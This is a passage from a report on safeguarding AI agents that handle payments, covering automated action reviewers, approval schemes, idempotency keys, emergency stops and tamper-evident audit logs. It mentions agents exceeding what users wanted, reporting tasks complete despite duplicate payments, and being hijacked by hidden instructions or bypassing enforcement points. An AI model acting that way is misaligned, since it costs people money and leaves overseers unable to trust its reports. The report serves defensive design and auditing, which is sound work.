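Anthropic's automated reviewer, a language model that checks the agent's proposed actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. This result concerns coding rather than payments, and Anthropic published it to support making automated review the default in its own product. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

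The reviewer did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic found that the reviewer let through 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

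An accounts-payable agent could make an unapproved payment if a reviewer treated the approval of last month's invoice as approval of this one. Ordinary software avoids this problem by checking for an unused approval that exactly matches the payment.

Outside testers have also found errors. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with invented attacks, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried to hijack coding agents with hidden instructions. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with OpenAI's automated reviewer, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. Against Claude models, no attacks succeeded with Anthropic's reviewer and only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test gives little evidence of how much that reviewer helped. Anthropic commissioned the Trajectory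 Labs tests, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### Two-person approval

A company can require two people to approve a large payment, so that a fraudster has to deceive or bribe both. The enforcement point should check that the approvers are different people, that neither requested the payment, and that both approved the same account and amount.

Two-person approval works badly if the second person signs because the first one did. Giving them different things to check helps. One might confirm the account by phone while the other confirms that the goods arrived.

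Replacing one of the human approvers with a second agent may not provide an independent check. EU authentication law requires that a breach of one element, such as a password or phone, not make the others unreliable, and the same test is useful for approvals. Two agents run by the same operator can easily fail it, because they may share a model that misreads the same invoice in the same way, and one administrator may be able to change the instructions of both. Giving the agents different roles, as FINOS suggests for high-risk approvals, doesn't remove these shared weaknesses.

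Delegation between agents makes this problem worse. Anthropic explains that when its main agent hands a task to a helper, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. If a hijacked accounts-payable agent asked a helper to approve the $8,400 payment, the helper might assume the company wanted it approved. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over.

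A second check adds little if it catches the same errors as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected only 6 commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

An agent would be a more independent check if a separate organisation ran it and it had its own sources of information and rules that the company couldn't change. A bank's fraud detection system is one example. But such a system has no authority to commit the company's money, so the company should count it as an extra safeguard and still require two people to approve.

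### A person at every payment

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account, and told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports a concern that customers might be unable to trace money that an agent has moved. Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, gives another reason in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*: "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer." Consumers also want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase, according to PYMNTS's own research, cited in its *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

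The argument against requiring human approval for every action is that people may soon approve requests without reading them. Constant requests also make an agent much less convenient. Banks benefit commercially if approval requirements keep customers' deposits in place, but wire transfers are hard to reverse regardless of the banks' interests.

The better policy depends largely on the number of payments. A customer whose agent makes two payments a week can read both requests, so Moynihan's rule adds very little work. A manager who receives 200 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them, and could approve the $8,400 payment that way.

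### Approval by threshold and by exception

With a threshold, the system asks a person only about payments above a certain amount. EU rules let providers skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €30. To stop a fraudster from making endless small payments, the provider must require it again after either €100 in total or five payments in a row, depending on which limit it uses. A fraudster who knows the threshold can stay below it, for example by sending a company an invoice for $4,900 when a manager must approve payments over $5,000.

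Approval by exception means asking a person to approve a payment when something about it is unusual, whatever the amount. EU payment providers may skip strong authentication for a payment they judge to be low-risk, but not if they detect signs such as abnormal spending or a known type of fraud. They may also skip it for payees on the customer's trusted list, although the customer must authenticate to add anyone to that list. The low-risk exemption applies only up to a maximum amount, and only while the provider's measured fraud rate stays at or below a reference rate. A company could similarly let its agents make more payments without approval, but only while losses stay low.

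The two methods work better together. The company could require a manager's approval if any of these is true:

- The payment is over $5,000.
- The company has never paid this account before.
- The supplier's details have changed in the past 30 days.
- Payments without approval have already reached $10,000 that day.

The $84 electricity bill would normally be paid without review, while the $4,900 invoice with a new account number would go to the manager, even after an employee had verified the account. But a false invoice from a familiar supplier for the usual amount would not meet any of these conditions. The company could catch some of these invoices by also sending a few randomly chosen ordinary payments for review.

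The company should also test its managers the way Anthropic tested its coders, by occasionally adding a fake request with an obvious problem to the queue and making sure it can't reach the bank. If managers approve many of the fakes, the company needs a clearer screen, fewer requests, or a rule that automatically blocks such payments.

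## Completing an action once, checking it and undoing it

Suppose an employee has verified the supplier's new account and a manager has approved the $8,400 payment. The enforcement point sends the request and the bank pays, but a network fault stops the bank's reply from arriving. The agent receives only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the money left. If it gives up, the supplier might go unpaid. If it tries again, the supplier might get $16,800. An error message wouldn't resolve the uncertainty either. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error from a web service doesn't prove that nothing happened.

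### The same payment sent twice

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the receiving service carry it out only once, however many copies arrive.

| Step | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company requests a payment of $8,400 | The company requests the same payment, labelled `pay-7731` |
| 2 | The bank pays, but its reply never arrives | The bank pays and stores the label with the result, but its reply never arrives |
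| 3 | The company sends the request again | The company sends the request again with the label `pay-7731` |
| 4 | The bank treats it as a new payment | The bank recognises the label and returns the stored result |
| Supplier receives | $16,800 | $8,400 |

The sender has to include the key in the first request and use the same key for each retry. Otherwise, the service has nothing to match the retry with, and the key gives no protection (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*). Services also discard old keys. Under the *RetryBench* test rules, a service kept keys for 24 hours, so a retry two days later could have repeated the action.

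Software outside the model should choose the key, so that the model can't pick an invalid one. Liu and colleagues simulated a timeout and showed models the valid key along with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. The study used four software tasks and wording that the researchers picked, so it doesn't show how often models would choose an invalid key when making payments.

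*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the request's contents and the time period. If software recomputed the key for each attempt, a retry in the next period would get a different key. Two genuine payments with identical contents in the same period would share a key, so the bank would make only one. It is safer to create a key when the manager approves the payment and store it with the approval. The enforcement point can then resend that payment without letting the approval cover a second one.

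### When the agent cannot know the outcome

Many services don't accept keys. The agent could check the account history for the payment before retrying, but a payment that the bank is still processing might not appear there. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone can't solve this problem.

The proof compares two cases that begin with the same timeout. In the first, the request never reached the bank, and in the second, it is waiting in the bank's systems and will go through later. Until it does, every check returns the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the payment in the first case must therefore pay twice in the second if the delay is long enough. If the agent completes the payment within time *T* of the timeout and the account history lags by time λ, any delay longer than *T* + λ produces a duplicate payment.

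If the bank guarantees to finish or drop every request within a fixed time, the agent can wait that long, plus the lag in the account history, and then check whether the request went through. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Li tested nine models on simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The whole study covered 25,930 runs. These are the results for the six most capable models:

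| What happened | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply never arrived | 0.5% |
| The service acted some time after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models rarely duplicated an action after a lost reply because they checked before trying again. When the service acted late, the check found no completed action, so they sent the request again. When the network delivered a request twice, the models received no error.

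In tests with four models, offering keys for every action that needed one cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late action produced a duplicate. When delays ranged unpredictably from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per run, while having software attach keys gave the right result in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes.

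Ordinary software can also cause duplicates without the model's involvement, because many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout. In Li's tests, automatic retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. A company should turn off these retries for payments that don't have a key.

The agent's own report is a poor way to find these mistakes, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Li simulated the services and deliberately introduced the faults, so the rates don't measure how often real agents pay twice. The results still show that a better model won't prevent every duplicate, because the information needed to avoid one may not exist yet when the agent acts.

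Liu and colleagues' test for a justified retry suggests this procedure for the $8,400 payment:

1. If the bank still has the key, send the same request again with the same key.
2. If there is no valid key, send the request again only if the bank confirms that the first attempt ended without a payment and can't go through later.
3. Otherwise, record the outcome as unknown, keep the $8,400 reserved in the budget, and have a person contact the bank.

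### Committing in stages

Staged execution divides an action into steps so that the company can back out before the last one. In a dry run, the service checks a request without carrying it out. For example, a bank might confirm that an account number is valid and that the account has enough money. A dry run alone guarantees little, because another payment could use up the balance a second later. A hold therefore sets aside the money, or a hotel room, for a limited time. The final commitment completes the payment or booking.

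Card payments have a built-in hold. When a hotel authorises CHF 640, the customer's bank reserves that amount without paying it. The hotel can later collect the money or release the hold. The hotel decides when to collect, so the hold gives the customer time to review the agent's choice only if the hotel agrees to wait.

| Payment type | Stages before payment | Getting the money back |
|---|---|---|
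| Card | Authorisation, then collection | The merchant can refund it; the cardholder can dispute it, often for several months |
| Ordinary bank transfer | Often a draft or a future payment date that the payer can cancel | The bank may be able to reverse a clear error or request a return |
| Instant bank transfer | Usually none once the bank accepts the order | The transfer is final within seconds; a return usually depends on the recipient |
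| Blockchain payment | None, unless the parties use an escrow program | No operator can reverse a confirmed payment; the recipient has to send the money back |

A customer can dispute a card payment to try to recover the money, but the merchant can contest the dispute, and a customer who merely dislikes the hotel the agent chose could lose. With an instant transfer or a blockchain payment, a thief may have moved the money before anyone notices. The issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but the payer can't count on this.

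The company should therefore require more checks before an irreversible payment. It could schedule an agent's first payment to any new account as an ordinary transfer for the next day, so that employees have time to cancel it.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for the agent's whole task, which would let them reverse all of the task's effects together. The paper also raises the question of how long a service should hold unfinished changes before cancelling them automatically, since too short a limit could cancel a legitimate task that takes hours.

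### A booked flight and no hotel

Suppose an agent books a flight and then finds that the only suitable hotel is full. The airline and the hotel have separate systems, so no single database can cancel the whole trip. The usual solution is a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks a long task into smaller transactions and gives each one a compensating action to run if a later step fails, such as cancelling the flight in this case.

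Ordering the steps well reduces the need for compensating actions. The agent could put a hold on the hotel room and check the flight's cancellation terms before buying either. It should leave any non-refundable purchase until last.

*Mnemosyne* (2026) distinguishes an undo, which exactly reverses an action, from compensation, which adds another action and leaves the first one in the history. A refund is compensation, and the customer might still lose a booking fee or money on the exchange rate, or have to pay more for the same flight. If the company pays the supplier $8,400 twice, it could miss payroll while it waits for a refund. Li counts a duplicate as a failure even when the agent later corrects it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

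Some actions have no adequate compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a sent email and recommends requiring explicit permission for such actions. The company should decide how it would compensate for an action before it lets an agent take it.

Compensation can also fail. The airline's reply to the cancellation might never arrive, so the cancellation needs its own idempotency key so that the agent can retry it safely. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, *SagaLLM* (2025), for relying on a language model to find the inputs for compensating calls, because the model could invent a booking number. Ordinary software should save the real booking number when the agent books the flight.

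Restoring an agent from a saved copy doesn't undo what it did in outside services, and can lead it to repeat those actions. An agent restored to the moment before it booked a flight has no memory of the booking and might buy the flight again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem and the remedy of keeping a separate record of actions that have already reached outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed 435 works, and only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's changes.

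### Comparing the result with the approval

A service can report that a call succeeded even if the call also made changes that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system for detecting such changes. In the paper's main example, an agent marks an invoice as paid in a database, which sets off a trigger, a rule that makes further changes automatically. The trigger creates a notification that nobody approved.

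EffectMatch handles the update as follows:

1. The company's application lists every change that it approves. The agent can't write this list. Here, the only approved change is the invoice's status, from pending to paid.
2. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current facts and to one attempt. If someone blocks the supplier in the meantime, the approval no longer works.
3. The database runs the command but holds the changes so that it can still cancel them.
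4. EffectMatch collects all the changes, including those that the trigger made.
5. It compares them with the approved list and saves its verdict, so that another program can't continue the task by mistake after a crash.

If *A* is the set of approved changes and *E* the set of observed changes, there are three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The record of changes is complete, and *E* = *A* | Keep the changes and let later steps run |
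| Diverged | The record is complete, but *E* ≠ *A* | Cancel the changes if possible and block later steps |
| Indeterminate | EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete | Cancel the changes if possible and block later steps |

The sets count repetitions, so two identical payments don't match an approval for one.

Zhang and colleagues first tested three database tasks. They left the agent's command unchanged but arranged for the database to make an extra change, omit a record or alter a value. AgentSpec, the rule-based check that Kamath and colleagues compared with Agent-C, accepted all 27 faulty results because the command followed the rules. EffectMatch rejected all 27, but accepted them when the researchers switched off its comparison step.

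A further test covered 12 shopping, customer support and travel tasks. EffectMatch rejected all 117 faulty results and accepted all 36 correct ones. A simpler system that cancelled changes only after an error message accepted all 117 faulty results. It also rejected 12 results that were correct despite a repeated call. EffectMatch accepted those 12.

In a larger test of 206 tasks, EffectMatch kept all 618 correct results and accepted no faulty ones. The approved changes came from earlier correct runs, so this test shows that the comparison works, but not that a company could list the right changes in advance. For the smaller tests, the approved changes were worked out by hand from each request, which would take considerable effort for every kind of task a real agent performs.

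The tests with live models show mainly that EffectMatch doesn't interfere with correct work. The models produced the correct result in all 108 runs, so it had no errors to catch. It initially failed to save 3 of the 54 results it handled. Changing how the software finished a task fixed this. The checks added about a millisecond to a typical business task.

EffectMatch is less powerful when the action happens at a bank, because the company can only read the account after a transfer is complete and can't cancel the transfer. In a test on GitHub, EffectMatch detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step, but the alterations stayed in place.

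The approved effect here would be one $8,400 debit to the account ending in 4471. If there were a second debit, the verdict would be "diverged", and if the bank statement were missing, it would be "indeterminate". In either case, the agent should do nothing that depends on the payment until a person has resolved the problem. If the manager had approved a thief's account, the verdict would still be "exact", because it only compares the effect with what was approved.

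### What an emergency stop must do

Closing an agent's program isn't enough to stop its actions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks and found cases in which an action took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains how this can happen. An agent might queue a payment just before an operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its program close. A separate program can still send the queued payment.

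| What is outstanding | What the stop must do |
|---|---|
| Queued calls | Refuse them at the enforcement point, including scheduled jobs and automatic retries |
| Actions in progress | Ask the provider to cancel; treat the outcome as unknown until the provider confirms it; send nothing again |
| Sub-agents | Stop each one and refuse any call that relies on the stopped agent's authority |
| Credentials | Revoke the agent's credentials and all those derived from them |

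A sub-agent that also works for another department can continue that department's work, but it needs separate authority to do so.

Zhu and Wang's design first withdraws the agent's authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each service then sets up a fence that refuses any later action relying on the old authority. Finally, each service accounts for every action it accepted before setting up its fence. The system declares the agent stopped only when all this evidence is complete, so the result remains uncertain if any service fails to answer.

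In scripted tests, cancelling the task did not stop an already scheduled action, and neither did withdrawing the authority without fences. Adding fences blocked the action. The tests used no real providers, so they show only that the design works as specified. The design also needs the providers' cooperation. If a bank offers no way to block a pending payment or learn its outcome, the company can't be sure that the agent has stopped affecting its account.

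The agent must not be able to interfere with the controls that stop it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building these controls outside the agent's reasoning process. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it. The controls should therefore verify the sender, or a stranger could freeze the company's payments.

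Stopping an agent doesn't reverse its completed actions. The Singapore document makes whoever controls the agent's operating environment responsible for reversing them when necessary. Employees need their own credentials for this work, because otherwise revoking the agent's credentials could leave nobody able to look up a payment or cancel a booking. The company should require new approvals for any unfinished payments if it later restarts the agent.

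## Records and audits

Suppose the $8,400 goes to the account ending in 4471, and three months later the supplier complains that it never received the money. An auditor has to find out whether an employee skipped the phone call, a manager approved the wrong account, or the agent got around the enforcement point. By then the company has moved its agent to a newer model and edited the supplier's record twice, so the auditor depends on what the company's systems recorded at the time of the payment.

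*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this kind of record an audit trail and defines it as a chronological ledger of events and decisions that includes their context and reveals tampering.

### What one record has to contain

| Field | Entry for the invoice | What the auditor can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company, through a named clerk | Whether that person could authorise the payment |
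| Agent and version | The agent's ID, model, prompt, tools and settings | Whether the company had tested this configuration |
| Mandate | The clerk's original words and any limits | Whether the payment was within the instruction |
| Arguments | $8,400, the invoice number, account 4471 | What the agent asked the bank to do |
| Policy version | Version 12 of the payment rules | Whether the rules then required a phone call |
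| Policy facts | Account verified at 9:12; no change to the supplier's details since | Whether the decision was right on the facts at the time |
| Approval | The manager's name, the time and the details on the screen | Whether the manager approved this payment before it ran |
| Result | The decision to allow, the key `pay-7731`, the bank's transaction number | Whether the money left, and how many times |

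The policy facts are the easiest to lose, because a supplier database normally shows only the account now on file. The enforcement point should copy the facts it used into the record, or store a version number that lets the auditor retrieve them.

Ordinary logs often lack several of these fields. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an individual's response to the consultation of that name, Erik P points out that these logs record what happened but not who authorised it or whether the agent's configuration matched the approved one. He proposes a receipt for every action, linked to a credential that works only with an approved configuration. His design also creates receipts for refused calls. Ten refused payments to the same new account, for example, could be the first evidence of an attack.

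The record of an approval needs more than a name and a time. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate for each action that also states whether withholding approval could have stopped it. In one class, software holds the action until a person decides, while in another it learns of the action only after it has happened. Both records might contain the word "approved", but a refusal could have kept the $8,400 in the company's account only in the first class.

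The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in a consultation report logging the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. AIUC, a startup that certifies and insures agents, objects in its response, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. AIUC would keep records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and results, and treat any explanation from the model as unverified.

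Sample code in the *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking industry group, records the approval of a $4,200 invoice with the rationale "Vendor verified, within delegated limit". If a model wrote that rationale after reading a fraudulent email, the log would contain a false statement. The auditor needs the verification entry from the supplier database instead of the rationale.

### A log that reveals changes

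A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Software computes a hash, a short code, from each entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:12, employee verifies account 4471 | None | `a91c` |
| 2 | 10:05, manager approves $8,400 to account 4471 | `a91c` | `5e07` |
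| 3 | 10:06, enforcement point sends payment `pay-7731` | `5e07` | `d23b` |

If the manager later edits entry 2 to show account 9026, its hash changes, say to `b860`, but entry 3 still contains `5e07`. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or reordering the entries would also break the chain.

An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every hash after the edit and leave no mismatch. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its auditor. An auditor who holds `d23b` could detect a rewritten log because it would end in a different hash. The auditor could also detect the removal of entry 3, which the chain alone would not reveal because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

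A digital signature from the enforcement point, as in Erik P's receipts, adds protection if the administrator can't use the signing key. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft specification from the vendor SwarmSync.AI, packages a signed hash chain with a script for checking it. An auditor should use separate software to check the chain, because anyone who could replace the log could replace the script too.

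Tamper evidence doesn't improve the agent's decisions. When Wang switched off the integrity features in a test, the system made the same decisions, but its records no longer had stable fingerprints for a reviewer to check.

If an outside party holds the latest hash, the chain proves that nobody has since altered, removed or reordered the earlier entries. It doesn't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system wrote an entry for every action. If the agent paid a thief through a browser that was logged in to the bank, the chain could be intact but omit the payment.

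### Matching the log to the bank's records

To look for missing entries, the auditor needs a record that the company didn't make. The auditor gets the transaction list directly from the bank and matches each payment to the log, ideally by a shared reference such as `pay-7731`.

| Bank's record | Company's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $8,400 to account 4471 | $8,400 to account 4471 | The records match |
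| $3,200 to account 9026 | Nothing | The agent bypassed the enforcement point, someone stole a credential, or the log lost an entry |
| Nothing | $640 payment, marked as complete | The bank is still processing it, or the log is wrong |
| $8,450 to account 4471 | $8,400 to account 4471 | The bank added a fee, or something changed the request after the check |

The company should investigate every unmatched transaction, however small, because whatever allowed an unexplained $3 payment might also allow one of $30,000. This is easier if the agents have their own bank account. In a shared account, payments that employees make by hand are also missing from the agents' log, so an improper payment is harder to notice.

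The same method works for other services. Railway's records confirmed the request that deleted PocketOS's database, but a log of approved tool calls would not have included it. Matching against a bank statement can't reveal calls that the enforcement point refused or data that the agent read. To check reads, the auditor needs the service's access log.

Shared references would help when several organisations check the same action. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an agreed internet standard, includes an optional hash of the action. Two systems that evaluate the action separately would compute the same hash, so an auditor could pair their receipts. The hash would need to cover a unique label for each payment, such as `pay-7731`, or the auditor could mistake two identical payments for one.

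A perfect match covers only the records compared. Even if all 412 payments at one bank match, the agent could have an account at another. IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), another individual draft, separates the result of matching records from any claim that the records are complete or that every action passed through the enforcement point. The draft deals with control instructions, but payment audits need the same separation.

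Wang defines receipt completeness as the share of an action's expected receipts that the system holds. It averaged 0.516 in Wang's tests because some simulated agent platforms supplied few receipts. The measure helps find gaps in the record of a known action, but it can't count an action that nobody recorded.

### An audit in four steps

The auditor starts by comparing the policy in the software with the policy that managers think they have, checking where each fact comes from, and finding out who can change the policy or the facts. AIUC argues that a review of the AI model alone can't establish whether the whole system is under control, since that also depends on the tools, permissions and approval steps. The auditor should therefore record which configuration the audit covers, and the company should repeat the relevant checks when it changes the model, a tool or a payment limit.

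The auditor next replays past decisions by giving the policy engine the recorded arguments, facts and policy version, and comparing each new decision with the old one. Using today's facts would give misleading results, because an account that was valid in March might be closed by June. Wang's software does this kind of replay and reports missing evidence, altered records, policy changes and materially different risk results. Replaying 10,000 decisions would take about nine minutes at 53 milliseconds each, the median in Uchibeke's tests, so there is little reason to replay only a sample. A successful replay shows only that the software applied its rules consistently.

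The auditor then tests forbidden sequences in an environment with no real money. For the invoice, the tests should include an approval that comes before the verification, an account that changes after the approval, one approval used twice, and two simultaneous requests for the last of the budget. Some tests should use legitimate payments to check that the controls let them through. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. It would allow AI attackers only where actions outside their scope couldn't harm critical systems. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but this precaution also makes sense for a company testing a payment agent.

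Finally, the auditor looks for routes around the enforcement point, because the other three steps examine only actions that reached it. The auditor will find some of these routes by trying to pay from the agent's computer. The auditor should also ask the bank for a list of every active token, user, stored card and standing payment on the company's accounts, then ask the company to explain each one. Any token that the enforcement point doesn't hold is a possible route.

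### How to read zero failures

Suppose the auditor makes 100 attempts to get a forbidden payment through, and all fail. The controls could still let through 1% of such attempts, because at that rate there is a 37% chance that all 100 would fail.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

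```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, *n* tests would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures.

| Independent tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 790 | 0.38% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The APort Vault replays produced no forbidden payments across 790 sessions, which supports a claim of a failure rate below about 0.38% if the sessions were independent. At 0.38%, a company that faced 1,000 similar attempts a year could expect about four to succeed. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. One failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would then need about 4,700 tests. If the company instead fixes the flaw that caused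 the failure, the count should start again, because the earlier tests were run on software it no longer uses.

Counting repeated or related tests separately inflates *n*. Running one test 3,000 times on deterministic software provides only one independent result. The 0.004% obtained by dividing 3 by the 69,297 replays in APort Vault is far too optimistic because many replays used the same participant's messages.

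The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. In Zhu and Wang's tests of their broker for acquired credentials, an independent checker rejected all 89 records that the researchers had tampered with. The formula gives a bound of 3.4%, but this isn't a meaningful failure rate because the researchers chose the cases and real tampering might look different. For a simple rule such as a $20,000 limit, reading the code and testing payments of $20,000 and $20,000.01 would be more informative than testing thousands of random amounts. Large samples are more useful where the outcome varies, as it does when a model judges whether a request is suspicious.

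### Standards and certificates

Buyers who can't run such an audit themselves may look for a standard or a certificate. Three current candidates do quite different jobs.

The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, defines points in an agent's operation where outside software can apply rules, such as before a tool call. According to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, a blog post by a contributor, ACS also covers structured logs and an inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory. This would give auditors records in a common format, but the standard doesn't determine whether a company's rules are any good. An early roadmap in a copy of the ACS repository starts with a preview of the specification and doesn't include a sample agent that supports refusing and modifying actions until version 3. Microsoft has a separate Agent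 Control Specification, also abbreviated to ACS, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor means.

Proof-Carrying Agent Actions applies to individual actions, and it could help an auditor replay them. The evidence for it is thin. Wang expanded 24 scenarios into 96 traces, and the system chose the intended response in all of them, while a set of fixed rules did so in 58.3%. But Wang withheld the scenarios and exact thresholds, so outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how hard it was.

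AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for companies that sell agents. In AIUC's example of an unauthorised refund, the evidence includes the list of permitted tools, transaction limits and records of tool calls, and a tester then attempts forbidden actions. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, says that auditors also review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. These checks are much better than a questionnaire, though Sensiba has a commercial interest in the scheme.

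A copy of the AIUC-1 requirements on myctrl.tools lists log storage as a core control but tamper-evident logs as only supplemental. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the vendor choose which agent to certify. A vendor could therefore certify its customer support agent and mention the certificate when selling its payment agent.

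Zeltser is more concerned about AIUC's independence. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. The vendor also chooses its own auditor. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money through insurance losses on certified agents. This is a real incentive, but its strength depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears itself, and it does little to prevent harm that the insurance doesn't cover.

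| | What it verifies | Maturity | Auditor's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Control Standard | Nothing by itself; it specifies controls and records that someone else can check | Early public specification | No auditor; a community project under OWASP |
| Proof-Carrying Agent Actions | Whether the record of one action is intact and the decision replays correctly | Research prototype with one withheld benchmark | None; the author ran the tests |
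| AIUC-1 | Whether a chosen agent had the required controls and how it performed in tests | In use since 2025, with annual audits and quarterly retests | Partial; outside auditors review evidence, but AIUC accredits them and runs the technical tests |

A buyer should ask to see the AIUC-1 report, not just the certificate, and check that it names the agent, model version and tools the buyer will use. The buyer should also check the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. None of these documents replaces matching the company's log against its bank's records, just as the certificate from Knight Capital's chief executive did not replace testing the router.

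### How much to record

Large banks agree that agents' actions should be traceable but want discretion over the details. JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to the FSB, says firms should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software. It also recommends that firms keep enough records to reconstruct who authorised a material action, within what scope, and how that authority passed from one agent to the next. In the invoice example, these records would connect a helper agent's payment to the clerk's instruction. The bank also suggests reviewing approval patterns to find people who approve everything.

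However, JPMorgan Chase asks the FSB to give examples of good practice rather than fixed technical requirements, and to let each firm decide what to record based on its own risk assessment. This is reasonable for balance enquiries, where full records would cost more than they are worth, but too weak for high-consequence actions. A firm that underestimates an agent's risk will keep fewer records of what the agent did, so an auditor would have the least evidence where the assessment was wrong. A fixed minimum, such as the eight fields above for every payment, would avoid this and still leave firms free to choose their software.

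The bank is stricter about its suppliers, and wants policymakers to expect outside technology providers to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with their customers. This is reasonable, because a bank can't record which model version made a decision unless the provider discloses it. But the same argument applies to the bank's own customers, who can't match their logs against records that the bank won't give them. The submission doesn't mention tamper-evident logs or matching logs against outside records.

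Privacy is the best reason not to record everything. A full log of the accounts-payable agent could contain suppliers' bank details, employees' salaries and every email the agent read, which would make the log a target for theft. AIUC warns that stored reasoning could also expose trade secrets and legally privileged material. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a summary of a draft international standard on AI logging, likewise describes balancing the depth of logging against its effects on privacy and performance.

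Erik P's receipts reduce the exposure by storing a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments themselves. A plain hash protects short values poorly, because a thief could hash every possible account number until one matched. Mixing a secret value into the hash prevents this. The auditor also needs the original arguments, so the company could keep them encrypted in a separate store with stricter access. If it later deletes a person's details from that store, the hash chain remains intact.

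Masking personal data also takes care. myctrl.tools lists masking among the typical evidence for AIUC-1's log storage control. If the software masked the whole account number, the auditor couldn't tell whether the $8,400 went to the account ending in 4471 or the one ending in 9026. Keeping the last four digits would identify the account without putting the full number in the log.

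## Who bears the loss and who can enforce the rules

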